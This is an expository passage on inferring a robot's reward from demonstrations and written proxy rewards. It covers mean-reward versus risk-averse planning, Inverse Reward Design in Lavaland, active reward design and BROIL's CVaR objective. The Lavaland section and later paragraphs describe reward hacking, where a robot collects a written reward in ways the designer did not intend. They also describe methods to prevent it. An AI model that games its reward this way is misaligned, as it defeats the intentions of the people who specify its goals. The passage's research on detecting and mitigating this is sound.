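E[Σ d(s; π) R(s; θ)] = Σ d(s; π) E[R(s; θ)] = Σ d(s; π) R̄(s).

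Here R̄ is the reward function averaged over the belief. The equation holds for every policy, so the policy with the highest expected return under the belief is also the best policy for R̄. It also minimises expected regret, because regret is the best possible return under θ minus the return of π, and the best possible return does not depend on π. This is why an average θ of 2.68 was enough to choose the path in the garden.

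So a robot that maximises expected return and will learn nothing more about θ acts exactly like a robot with a fixed reward. The evidence determines that reward, but the remaining uncertainty doesn't affect the robot's behaviour. For example, the robot treats a cell that is certainly worth 1 exactly like a cell that is equally likely to be worth −99 or 101.

Ramachandran and Amir proved this as a theorem about the combined losses from every starting state, and claimed it for any of the usual ways of combining them. It holds for the sum of the losses, but it can fail when minimising the expected largest loss, because a policy can lower that value by having its losses from different starting states occur under the same θ.

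A program can also estimate the mean reward without computing a belief over rewards. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on behaviour paired with known rewards to predict the reward of a state directly. With enough data, a network that minimises squared error will output the average reward given the behaviour, which is all that a planner that maximises expected return needs. This requires a training set with known rewards, in which people behave as they will when the network is used.

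The equivalence with the mean reward fails if the robot is averse to risk, because the spread of the belief then matters as well as its mean. It also fails if the robot can learn more about θ while acting, because the derivation used one policy for every θ, and a robot that learns something about θ can then act differently. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study a robot whose designer will reveal the true reward later. Until then, the best policy balances the mean reward against keeping the robot able to pursue whatever reward the designer reveals. If the designer never reveals it, the best policy maximises the mean reward.

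Methods that work with action values can accidentally assume that the robot will learn the true reward before its later choices. Suppose a robot can collect 6 now or walk to a fork with 10 down one side and nothing down the other, and it considers each side equally likely to hold the 10. Without discounting, the fork is worth 10 under either reward to a robot that knows which one is true, so the sampled optimal values average 10 and the robot goes to the fork. If it can't find out which side is right, it will collect only 5 on average. ValueWalk's apprentice on the control problems would make the same mistake, because it takes the action with the highest median sampled value. It still came close to the expert's performance on those problems after 15 demonstrations.

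### The mean reward and the mean parameters

For a linear reward, averaging the weights gives the mean reward, since E[θ·φ(s)] = E[θ]·φ(s). This includes a grid world with one parameter per cell. For a non-linear reward, the robot has to average the rewards themselves. Suppose R = −θ² and θ is equally likely to be 2 or −2. The reward is −4 in both cases, so its mean is −4, but the mean θ is 0, which gives a reward of 0. A robot that averages θ first will therefore turn down an alternative with a known reward of −1 and receive a reward of −4 for certain.

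Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, use a grid world with a less artificial non-linear reward. The robot collects coins, and a cell with n coins is worth

R = 10 / (1 + exp(−θ₁(n − θ₀))) + θ₂.

The reward rises from low to high around θ₀ coins, θ₁ sets how sharply it rises, and θ₂ shifts every reward equally. Suppose θ₁ = 5, θ₂ = 0, and the robot believes θ₀ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2.5. The mean reward is 4.6 for one coin and 5.4 for two. At the mean θ₀ of 1.5, the rewards are 0.8 and 9.2. If two coins lie one step further away than a single coin and γ is 0.8, the single coin is worth more under the mean reward (4.6 against 4.3), but the two coins are worth more under the mean parameters (7.4 against 0.8).

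Balakrishnan and colleagues also found parameter values far apart that explain the demonstrations equally well, and the point halfway between two such values may explain them badly. This problem is severe for neural networks, because two networks can compute the same reward with their hidden units in a different order, and averaging their weights will generally produce a network that computes something else. With a set of samples, it is simple to compute the reward under each sampled θ and average the results instead. Computing the exact average over the whole belief is harder. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), which scores a language model's partly finished chains of reasoning, defines its prediction as such an average and describes the inference it requires as generally intractable.

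### One cell of unknown reward

The QVIRL paper shows the effect of risk aversion in a small grid world. The robot knows the reward of every cell almost exactly, except for the one in the middle of the right-hand column. Its prior for that cell's reward has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. The goal is in the top right corner, γ is 0.8 and β is 1. The robot watches one demonstration, which is consistent with either crossing the unknown cell or avoiding it.

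The robot then plans from the bottom right corner, directly below the unknown cell. Under the mean reward, going up through the cell is worth 8.0 and going left around it is worth 5.2, so the robot goes through. If it plans with the mean minus two standard deviations, going through is worth 2.7, so it goes around.

The fall from 8.0 to 2.7 comes almost entirely from the one uncertain cell. After the demonstration, the standard deviation of that cell's reward is a little over 3. The reward arrives a step later and is multiplied by 0.8, so each standard deviation of caution lowers the value of crossing by about 2.6. The robot changes its route at roughly one standard deviation. The demonstration doesn't show whether one or two is the right amount, so the designer has to choose.

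The cautious reward is a single reward function, so an ordinary planner can use it. Unlike the mean reward, it depends on how uncertain the robot is. If further evidence narrowed the belief without changing the mean, the penalty would shrink and the robot would start to cross.

### Returns on a hundred boards

On the 100 random boards, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues compared planning for the mean reward with planning for the average return over the worst tenth of the belief. They scaled the returns so that random behaviour scores 0 and the best policy scores 100 under the true reward. The last two columns show how every policy performs under ValueWalk's belief.

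| Belief and aim | True reward | Average over belief | Worst tenth of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, worst tenth | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, worst tenth | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, worst tenth | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Best policy for the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

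Planning for the mean reward under ValueWalk's belief gives the highest average return over that belief, as the theorem requires. The policy that is best under the true reward scores poorly by comparison, because it passes through cells that the demonstrations never reached. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells.

Caution helped little with the two better beliefs. It raised the worst-tenth score by 2.2 points for ValueWalk and 0.7 for QVIRL, and both gains were smaller than the standard errors of those scores. It also lowered QVIRL's average return by 17 points. The researchers take QVIRL's lower worst-tenth score as a sign that it approximates the tails of the belief less well than the mean. Caution helped most with AVRIL's belief, where planning for the mean reward did worse than moving at random.

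QVIRL can handle problems much larger than a grid. It learned to play two Atari games from raw pixels, with 20 demonstrations for each. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that doesn't keep a distribution over rewards. These differences are within or close to the noise, so keeping a distribution did not make play much worse. The results don't show whether the distribution was accurate, because there are no reference samples to compare it with for problems of this size.

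The conditions also favoured QVIRL. The demonstrators were all computer programs that followed the Boltzmann model, and the researchers gave QVIRL the β that generated their moves. On the random boards it also had the right transition rule and nearly the right prior. In a separate test with wrong values of β, overestimating the demonstrator's reliability generally did more harm than underestimating it. With few demonstrations, QVIRL did best with a β below the true one. The researchers left estimating β together with the action values to future work.

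## Treating the designer's written reward as evidence

People also tell robots what they want by writing rewards for them. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about risks from AI, Dylan Hadfield-Menell describes how a company might develop a robot that tidies living rooms. The company builds a warehouse full of sample rooms, and its engineers adjust the reward until the robot behaves well in all of them. The robot then goes to homes containing things that were not in the warehouse.

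*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. Most robots would instead keep maximising the written reward in a new environment, including whatever value it happens to give to unfamiliar things. The paper compares its approach to how people understand each other. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because otherwise the speaker would have said so. Similarly, a robot can draw conclusions about the intended reward from the designer's choice of the written one for the environment she had in mind.

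### A reward chosen for one environment

The central assumption is that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she wants in the training environment. Let θ be the weights of the intended reward and θₚ the weights of the proxy she writes. A robot that plans for θₚ in the training environment has feature counts μ(θₚ). The probability that she writes θₚ is then

P(θₚ | θ) = exp(β θ·μ(θₚ)) / Z(θ),

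where Z(θ) makes the probabilities of all possible proxies sum to 1. This is the Boltzmann model with written rewards as the options, and β says how good the designer is at choosing among them. The numbers in θₚ matter only through the behaviour they produce.

In the garden, the dirt path takes four steps and the grass path takes two, and each grass cell lowers the owner's reward by either 0 or 3. If she writes a grass penalty of 3, her robot takes the dirt path, as it would with a penalty of 1.5 or 30. If half of the penalties she could have written lead to the dirt path, the robot always takes the best path, and β is 1, then the robot's belief that she minds the grass rises from 0.5 to 0.89, exactly as if it had watched her walk round the lawn once.

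*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the intended reward as unknown, but assumes that the proxy is independent of the environment given the intended reward. That assumption fails if the designer tunes the proxy by watching the robot in the same environment. Inverse reward design relies on such tuning to connect the proxy to behaviour the designer approved of.

### A planning problem inside the constant

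The constant in the observation model is

Z(θ) = ∫ exp(β θ·μ(θ′)) dθ′,

where θ′ runs over every proxy the designer could have written. There may be infinitely many of them, and the program has to solve a planning problem for each one to find its feature counts. The constant doesn't cancel in Markov chain Monte Carlo either, because it depends on θ and so differs between the current sample and the proposed one. Statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable.

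Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first replaces the integral with a sum over a finite sample of proxies θ₁, …, θ_N:

Z(θ) ≈ exp(β θ·μ(θ)) + Σ exp(β θ·μ(θᵢ)).

The program can compute the feature counts of the sampled proxies once and reuse them. The extra first term covers the case where the designer writes down θ itself. (This term appears in the paper without the exponential, apparently by mistake.) The researchers found that including the term helped. Without it, the sum is too small when none of the sampled proxies serves θ well, and θ looks more probable than it should.

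The second approximation replaces the proxies with trajectories, which gives

P(θ | θₚ) ∝ [exp(θ·μ(θₚ)) / Σ exp(θ·φ(ξ))]^β P(θ),

where the sum runs over all trajectories ξ in the training environment. The expression in square brackets is Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy likelihood for a demonstration with feature counts μ(θₚ). Raising it to the power β has the same effect as seeing β such demonstrations. So the robot works out what it would do in the training environment under the written reward, pretends that the designer demonstrated this β times, and runs ordinary IRL. The more it trusts her to write good rewards, the more demonstrations it pretends to have seen.

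In the garden, both approaches give a belief of 0.89 when β = 1. When β = 2, the original model gives 0.982 and the pretended demonstrations give 0.985.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world called Lavaland. The robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map is 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the designer never thinks of lava. The test map is 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava.

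In the simplest version, the robot has one feature for each type of terrain, including lava. Every trajectory on the training map has a lava count of zero, so the weight on lava is multiplied by zero in both the numerator and every term of the normalizing constant. The written reward is therefore just as likely if the true lava weight is −100 as if it is +100. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, the robot's belief about it stays at the prior, however good the designer is and whatever lava weight the proxy contains.

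A second version models reward hacking, in which a robot collects the written reward in a way the designer did not intend. Two sensors each report whether a cell is dirt, grass or target, and on the training map they always agree. The evidence therefore constrains only the sum of the two sensors' weights for each terrain. If the target should be worth 1, the weights could be 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 5 and −4. On the test map, the first sensor reads lava as target and the second reads it as grass. A written reward that puts all its weight on the first sensor makes lava look as good as the target. A robot that treats the written reward as evidence is very uncertain about the value of a lava cell, but still values the real target at about 1 because both sensors read it as target.

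The other two versions replace the terrain features with 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a Gaussian distribution that depends on the terrain. The designer wants +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, she fits a linear reward to 1,000 examples of these three terrains. In the other, she trains a classifier to recognise them and assigns the rewards to its output. Many sets of 50 weights give the same rewards for the three familiar terrains but different rewards for lava, so the robot can be uncertain about lava without having a feature that identifies it.

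### Planning for the worst sample

A robot that maximises expected return uses only the mean reward, which for lava comes entirely from the prior. Hadfield-Menell told the AXRP podcast that such a robot may well drive straight through the lava because, as far as it knows, the lava could be a magic carpet that takes it to the gold.

Suppose each step has a reward of −1, and the target is four steps away through one lava cell or eight steps away around it. In five samples from the robot's belief, the reward for lava is −9, −4, 1, 3 and 9, which average 0. The expected return is then −4 for the direct route and −8 for the detour, so a robot that maximises expected return crosses the lava. Under the worst sample, the direct route has a return of −13, so a robot that plans for the worst case goes around.

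The paper defines the worst case in two ways. In the first, the robot scores each whole trajectory by the sample that is worst for it:

maximise over ξ: min over i of θᵢ·φ(ξ).

In the second, it takes the worst sample separately at every time step:

maximise over ξ: Σ min over i of θᵢ·φ(sₜ), summed over the steps t.

Both versions resemble Syed and Schapire's game, except that the opponent can choose only from samples that fit the written reward. The per-step version is easy to compute because the minimum in each state defines a single cautious reward that an ordinary planner can use. The trajectory version needs a different method, such as linear programming, because the value of one step depends on the rest of the trajectory.

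The per-step method is more pessimistic. Suppose one sample gives +1 to moss and −1 to gravel, and another gives the reverse. A route with one cell of each totals 0 under both samples, but the per-step method scores it at −2.

Planning step by step nevertheless proved much more robust in the experiments, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because they used few samples. Planning over whole trajectories requires a single sample that gives every dangerous terrain a bad reward, while planning step by step requires only one such sample for each terrain, which can be a different one each time. Suppose each sample has an independent 20 per cent chance of giving a bad reward to each of three unfamiliar terrains. With ten samples, there is a 71 per cent chance that every terrain gets a bad reward from at least one sample, but only an 8 per cent chance that at least one sample gives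 all three a bad reward.

The robot also becomes more cautious when it draws more samples, even if the evidence is the same. If its belief about lava is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, the lowest of ten samples is −7.7 on average, and the lowest of a hundred is −12.5. In the example above, the robot would typically accept a detour of up to 11 steps with ten samples and up to 16 with a hundred. Risk measures that average over a fixed share of the worst cases do not have this problem.

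### Rewards need a reference point

Worst-case planning has another difficulty. Hadfield-Menell's first attempt failed completely because the worst case often depended more on arbitrary constants in the sampled rewards than on real differences between the rewards. He told AXRP that it took him a long time to find this out.

Suppose two options have feature counts (10, 5) and (4, 6), and there are two plausible sets of weights, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). Subtracting (4, 6) from the features of both options doesn't change which option is better under A or under B, or by how much.

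| Option | Return under A | Return under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, original features | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Second, original features | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| First, shifted features | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| Second, shifted features | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worst-case planner chooses the first option before the shift and the second after it. After the shift, the second option is worth 0 under all weights, so this planner would choose the first only if it were worth more than 0 under every sample of the weights. A planner that maximises the average return chooses the first both times.

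The written reward cannot determine whether the features should include a constant offset. Adding a vector φ₀ to the features of every training trajectory multiplies both the numerator of the observation model and every term of its normalizing constant by exp(β θ·φ₀). The factor cancels, so the belief about θ stays the same. The robot therefore needs a reference point whose value is the same under every sample of θ before it can compare the samples' worst cases.

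Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three:

- The starting state is worth 0 under every sample. When the samples disagree strongly about everything else, the robot tries to stay where it is.
- The feature counts μ(θₚ) from the training map are worth 0. An uncertain robot then tries to reproduce the mix of features it would have had in training. This is Syed and Schapire's game, with the robot's own training behaviour in place of the expert's.
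- Each sample's return is reduced by log Σ exp(θᵢ·φ(ξ)), summed over all trajectories. What remains is the log-probability of the trajectory under the maximum entropy model, so the robot looks for a route that compares well with the alternatives under every sample.

The training feature counts worked best as the reference point. The researchers think this is because the two maps are so similar that the robot can usually find a route like those in training, and they expect the best choice to vary between situations. Hadfield-Menell draws the general lesson that a designer who wants the robot to act differently when it is unsure has to specify what it should do, because the robot's belief is then too uncertain to guide it. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, worried that a robot that interprets its reward would be harder to predict than one that follows it literally. Hadfield-Menell answered in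 part that the designer can use the reference point to build in some predictable behaviour.

### How the robots fared

The main experiment compared a robot that takes the proxy literally with robots that each use one approximation of the belief and plan for the worst case. It measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. The paper shows these shares only in bar charts, with axes that run to 40 per cent for the two versions with terrain features and 80 per cent for the two without.

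With terrain features, inverse reward design reduced both the side effect and the reward hacking, and the researchers say it avoided them reliably. Results were similar when the designer fitted her reward directly to the 50 raw numbers. All the robots did considerably worse when she used a classifier. The literal robot classified each cell before scoring it, so it had a good chance of mistaking at least one lava cell for the target. The cautious robots had to find a linear reward on the raw numbers that explained behaviour based on the classifier's output, and no such reward fits that behaviour easily.

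The measure covers only lava, so a robot that never left its starting cell would have scored perfectly. No human designers took part. The proxies were random in the first two versions, and the researchers fixed them in the others. The researchers also chose their planner by comparing alternatives on the first two versions, so the later results on those versions are somewhat less independent. The results on raw observations are stronger evidence in this respect.

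### Lava or a pot of gold

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to worst-case planning, which is that the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, even a giant pot of gold. In the example with five samples, the worst-case planner would behave the same way if the highest sample were 900 instead of 9.

Filan asked why the robot should not maximise expected return. Hadfield-Menell answered that the robot would then usually behave much as if it followed the proxy literally. He defended caution as a rough substitute for knowledge missing from the prior. The experiments used a Gaussian prior, which makes a disaster and an equally large windfall equally likely, whereas people may have good reason to think that disasters are more likely or more extreme. Filan pointed out that heavy tails alone would not justify caution, since the bad tail has to be heavier than the good one,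 and Hadfield-Menell agreed. The case for the worst-case planner therefore depends on a belief about unfamiliar things that is missing from the robot's model. Where unfamiliar things are mostly harmless or useful, the planner would give up a lot of reward for little protection.

Linear rewards limit the method too. If the robot saw each terrain as a mixture of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three colours would represent the intended reward well. The model also assumes that the designer's errors are random, although people may make the same mistake every time.

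### Asking the designer to choose between rewards

The robot could ask about the unfamiliar cell and avoid both mistakes. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) replaces the single written reward with a series of small choices. At each turn the designer sees a few candidate rewards and picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment.

Their example is a program that buys flights. Alice would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stop and 3 dollars to avoid flying overnight. Her first reward penalises only price, and the program picks a 6-dollar flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, the program picks the best flight, at 7 dollars, and she considers the job done. The program never wrongly picks an overnight flight after that, so she forgets to penalise them. Ordinary inverse reward design learns that the 7-dollar flight is best, but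 not how Alice would rank the others.

The active version asks her to choose between two rewards that both ignore stops. An agent optimizing the first would buy a 6-dollar overnight flight, and an agent optimizing the second would buy an 8-dollar daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants most, but her choice of the second reward shows that she dislikes flying overnight. If a perfectly rational designer picks one of ten possible proxies, her choice has only ten possible outcomes, while a series of pairwise choices could reveal her full ranking of the ten, which is one of 3.6 million.

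Small questions also remove most of the difficulty with the constant Z(θ), because the sum runs over only the few rewards on offer. To choose a question, the program maximises the expected information gain,

H(answer) − E[H(answer | θ)],

where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term favours questions whose answer the program can't predict. The second rules out questions that are unpredictable only because Alice would be nearly indifferent between the options. Alternatively, the program can fix most of the weights and let her adjust one or a few with sliders while she watches the effect on behaviour. Other methods ask people to compare trajectories directly, but a single setting of the sliders is a choice among hundreds of rewards.

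Mindermann and colleagues tested this on flights with 20 features and on a grid with 20 hot or cold objects, and measured regret in new environments. A single choice from the full set of proxies was more informative than a small first question, but after as few as five questions, even randomly chosen small questions led to lower regret than repeated choices from the full set. Choosing the questions for their information gain reduced regret further. The program could also learn a quadratic reward from questions about linear ones. When it was wrongly set up to treat the true reward as linear, its uncertainty fell but regret remained high.

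A simulated designer answered all the questions, and the program was given her β. The paper acknowledges that the method also leaves the lava problem unsolved. If the training map has no lava, questions about behaviour on that map can't reveal anything about lava's weight in the reward.

### Maps with new terrain

One remedy, used in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), is to have the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments. The robot treats all of these rewards as evidence about the same θ. If one of the environments contains lava, the reward she writes for it can give the robot evidence about how she values lava. The paper reports that this approach makes the designer's work easier and improves performance.

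In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), the robot collects environments as it encounters them. Once it has a batch, it chooses one question and asks the designer to answer it separately for each environment, then carries the updated belief into the next batch. A risk-averse planner is supposed to keep the robot safe until it has learned about a new terrain.

In a simulated grid world, the single-environment method came close to optimal after about 50 questions but never identified the exact reward. The batch method identified it after 10, 15 or 30 answers, depending on the number and sizes of the batches. The best result took only one question, but the designer had to answer it in ten environments. When each batch introduced new features, the method needed about 40 answers. Liampas chose questions in a way that took less computation than the best methods in the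 2018 paper, and a program that knew the true reward again supplied the answers.

The risk-averse planners did less well. Liampas tested planners that maximised the worst case over 10 or 100 samples, and others that maximised the mean reward minus 1 or 100 times its variance. Subtracting the variance once gave the best balance between reward and certainty. While the belief was still broad, that planner's returns varied less across the plausible rewards than those of a planner that maximised expected reward, but it got much less true reward. It caught up only when the belief was nearly certain and both planners were optimal. Some of the cautious robots stayed near the start and ignored the goal, which Liampas calls "blindness to success". Caution might look better on maps with a rare, heavily penalised terrain, which is the case it is meant for.

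The pot-of-gold objection also applies to more recent methods, which try to correct or discount the proxy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures a policy's misalignment by the average absolute gap between the proxy and the true reward in the situations the policy visits, and aims to reduce it by weakening the robot's learning wherever a large gap is likely. But the absolute gap is just as large when the proxy omits gold as when it omits lava, so a policy can score well by avoiding both.

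*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trains a policy on the written reward, then has a person compare that policy's trajectories with those of a trusted reference policy. It changes the reward only for transitions that the written reward overrates, on the view that a few such repairs may be enough to restore near-optimal behaviour. For example, a robot that drives into lava because the written reward overrates it would give the person an error to correct. If the written reward underrates gold, the robot has no reason to go there, and even if it reached the gold, the repair rule would not raise the gold's reward.

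## Balancing average and worst-case return

A planner that maximises mean reward drives through the unfamiliar lava, and one that plans for the worst case gives up the pot of gold. Which mistake matters more depends on the job. A self-driving car that meets an unknown object in the road should slow down or change lanes, but a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern can usually carry on. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use these two cases to argue for planners between the extremes. Their method, BROIL, starts with a belief about θ, which can come from demonstrations, a written reward or a prior, and lets the designer choose how cautiously the robot acts on it.

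### Two ways to measure the tail

Suppose a robot must choose between two routes, and ten reward functions are equally likely to be the correct one. The short route returns −2 under nine of them and −12 under the tenth, while the long route always returns −4. The short route has the better average return, −3, but the long route has the better worst case.

Value at risk (VaR) is the best return that a policy reaches with probability at least α under the belief:

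VaR_α[X] = the largest x for which P(X ≥ x) ≥ α.

With α = 0.9, the short route's VaR is −2, because it returns at least −2 under nine of the ten rewards. The VaR would still be −2 if the route returned minus a million under the tenth. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction 1 − α of the belief. Here that fraction is the tenth reward alone, so the short route's CVaR is −12.

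VaR is also hard to optimise. If a second shortcut returns −12 under a different one of the ten rewards and −2 under the rest, each shortcut has a VaR of −2. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between them, its expected return is −7 under two of the ten rewards, and its VaR falls to −7. Because mixing two equally good policies can produce a much worse one, a program that improves a policy in small steps can get stuck at one that isn't the best. Brown and colleagues cite a proof that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The coin toss raises CVaR, however, from −12 to −7. Mixing two policies never gives a CVaR below the average of their separate CVaRs, so a policy that no small step can improve is the best one.

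For a fixed policy, by contrast, a program can estimate VaR by sorting the results under the sampled rewards. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) use this estimate to decide when a robot should ask for help. The robot estimates how much return its current policy might lose from each starting state, asks about the state with the largest VaR of loss, and stops when this VaR is below the user's threshold for every state. On small grids, choosing a question took 0.01 seconds, compared with 866 seconds for a method based on information gain, although the robot learned more from each question with the slower method.

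### The objective and its linear program

Let V(π; θ) be the expected return of policy π under θ. BROIL chooses the policy that maximises

λ E[V(π; θ)] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[V(π; θ)],

where λ is between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 1 gives the best policy for the mean reward, and λ = 0 considers only the tail. In the example with two routes, the short route scores −3λ − 12(1 − λ) = 9λ − 12 and the long route scores −4, so the choice switches at λ = 8/9. The short route gains 1 in the mean and loses 8 in the tail. The ratio λ/(1 − λ) says how much tail return the robot will give up for one more unit of mean return, and at λ = 8/9 it is exactly 8.

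To find the best policy, the program chooses how often the robot should take each action in each state. Let u(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. These frequencies cannot be negative, and for every state s they must satisfy

Σ u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′),

where p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s. The first sum runs over actions, and the second over all earlier states and actions. The equation says that every visit to a state is either a start there or an arrival from somewhere else. The return under a sampled reward, Vᵢ = Σ u(s, a) R(s, a; θᵢ), is linear in the frequencies.

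CVaR needs some care when the belief is a finite set of samples. Averaging all returns at or below the VaR would give −3 for the short route, since all ten returns are at or below −2. Brown and colleagues use a formula from 2000 that handles such ties:

CVaR_α[X] = max over σ of { σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α) }.

For the short route, σ = −2 gives −2 − (0.1 × 10)/0.1 = −12, as it should. The program then needs one extra variable zᵢ per sampled reward, for the amount by which the return falls short of σ. If pᵢ is the probability of sample i, the complete problem is to maximise

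λ Σ pᵢVᵢ + (1 − λ) [σ − Σ pᵢzᵢ / (1 − α)]

over u, σ and z, with zᵢ ≥ σ − Vᵢ, zᵢ ≥ 0 and the conditions on u. Everything is linear, so a standard solver finds the exact optimum. The robot then takes each action in proportion to its frequency in that state. A laptop solved a grid of 3,600 cells in about two minutes, not counting the time needed to produce the belief.

### When to replace machine parts

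The first experiment uses only a prior, without demonstrations. A factory machine ages through four states, and in each state the factory can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing costs little on average, but its cost has a long tail that grows as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 rewards from the prior and set α = 0.99, so the CVaR is an average over the worst 20.

With λ = 1, the policy never replaces parts. As λ falls, it begins to replace them some of the time, and with λ = 0 it sometimes replaces them in the second and third states and always does in the fourth. The randomness is a hedge, like the coin toss between the two shortcuts. The researchers report that giving up a little mean return made the worst outcomes much better.

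### A demonstration that leaves a gap

The second experiment uses a small grid of white and red cells whose rewards the robot doesn't know. The one demonstration reaches the exit over white cells, which suggests that the demonstrator prefers white to red and wants to leave. It doesn't show what to do in the top right corner, where the shortest way out crosses red. Brown and colleagues used Bayesian IRL to draw 2,000 samples from the belief and set α = 0.95.

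The policy for the mean reward takes the shortcut through red. Maximum entropy IRL, which tries to match the demonstrator's feature counts, gives a very random policy that sometimes crosses red and sometimes moves away from the exit. LPAL, a linear-programming version of Syed and Schapire's game from 2008, avoids red. But it also tries to match the demonstrator's counts exactly, so it too moves erratically and doesn't always leave quickly.

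The policy BROIL produces depends on whether it guards against a low return, V(π; θ), or a low margin over the demonstrator, V(π; θ) − V(π_E; θ), where π_E is the demonstrator's policy. The second form is called baseline regret. With λ = 0, the policy from the first form takes a shortcut through one red cell, while the policy from the second avoids red cells altogether.

A simplified version shows why. The detour crosses five white cells, like the demonstrator's path, and the shortcut crosses one white cell and one red cell. The belief contains two possible reward functions. Each white cell gives a reward of −3 under A and −1 under B, and each red cell gives −4 under A and −9 under B.

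| Route | Return under A | Return under B | Margin under A | Margin under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | −15 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut | −7 | −10 | +8 | −5 |

In absolute terms, the detour's worst return is −15 and the shortcut's is −10, so a cautious robot takes the shortcut to cross fewer white cells. When return is measured relative to the demonstrator's, the penalty for white cells cancels out of the detour. The only remaining risk is that red is much worse than white, so the robot takes the detour. The absolute and relative forms always agree at λ = 1, because the demonstrator's mean return is the same whatever the robot does.

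The human's return also supplies the reference point that worst-case planning needs. But using it makes the robot treat departures from her path as risky wherever it is unsure about the reward, even if her path was a poor one. The robot can still do better than she did where it is confident that a feature is good or bad.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead measure regret, the gap between a policy's return and that of the best policy under the same reward. The detour's worst-case regret is 8 and the shortcut's is 5, so the robot takes the shortcut. In their tests on a language model, a separate reward model stood in for the intended reward. The peak score was 0.79 when training against the worst-case return, 1.20 with ordinary training, and 1.43 when training against the worst-case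 regret.

The comparison on the grid favours BROIL in two ways. There was no true reward to test against, so Brown and colleagues compared the policies' returns on the samples BROIL had optimised over, where no policy can have a higher CVaR than the one that maximises it. They also allowed LPAL's feature weights to have either sign, since the task was to learn which features are good, and this reduces LPAL's game to imitation. Still, the experiment shows that a method using the belief can act sensibly where matching fails.

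### Learning by policy gradient

The linear program needs a finite list of states and a known transition rule. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements with a method they call PG-BROIL. It trains a neural network policy by repeating four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Score the trajectories under every sampled reward to estimate the policy's return under each.
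3. Find the best σ by trying each of these returns.
4. Make actions that scored well more likely. Reward i has weight pᵢ[λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α)] if its return is at or below σ, and pᵢλ otherwise.

With ten equally likely rewards, α = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, a reward in the tail counts eleven times as much as one outside it. Training therefore concentrates on the rewards under which the policy currently does badly. The extra scoring takes more computation but no more experience in the environment.

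In one test with a known prior, a robot heads for a goal past grey patches. Crossing a patch probably earns a bonus of 40 or 50 but carries a 5 per cent chance of a 500 penalty, for an average of +5. The robot cuts straight through the patches when λ is high and goes around them when it is low. Training became unstable near λ = 0, where the resulting policy had a lower mean and a worse tail than the policy for λ = 0.2.

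Javed and colleagues then used beliefs learned from a few comparisons between demonstrations. One robot had to collect litter in a white area and stay out of its grey border. A robot arm had to reach a target, sometimes past a region that no demonstration had entered. The table gives average results per episode, which lasted 100 steps for the litter robot and 200 for the arm.

| Method | Litter collected | Steps in grey border | Arm: steps in unknown region | Arm: steps at target |
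|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrated actions | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| Single best-fitting reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| RAIL, cautious about chance | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

On the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL landed 23.9 more hits than it took, and the best rival managed 1.7.

The mean-reward method is the most informative comparison because it inferred the belief in the same way and differed only in its objective. For the arm, the sampled weights on the unknown region ranged from −1 to +1 and happened to have a positive mean, so the mean-reward policy often entered the region. Those steps count against it in the table, but as the pot-of-gold objection points out, they would have counted in its favour if the region had been valuable.

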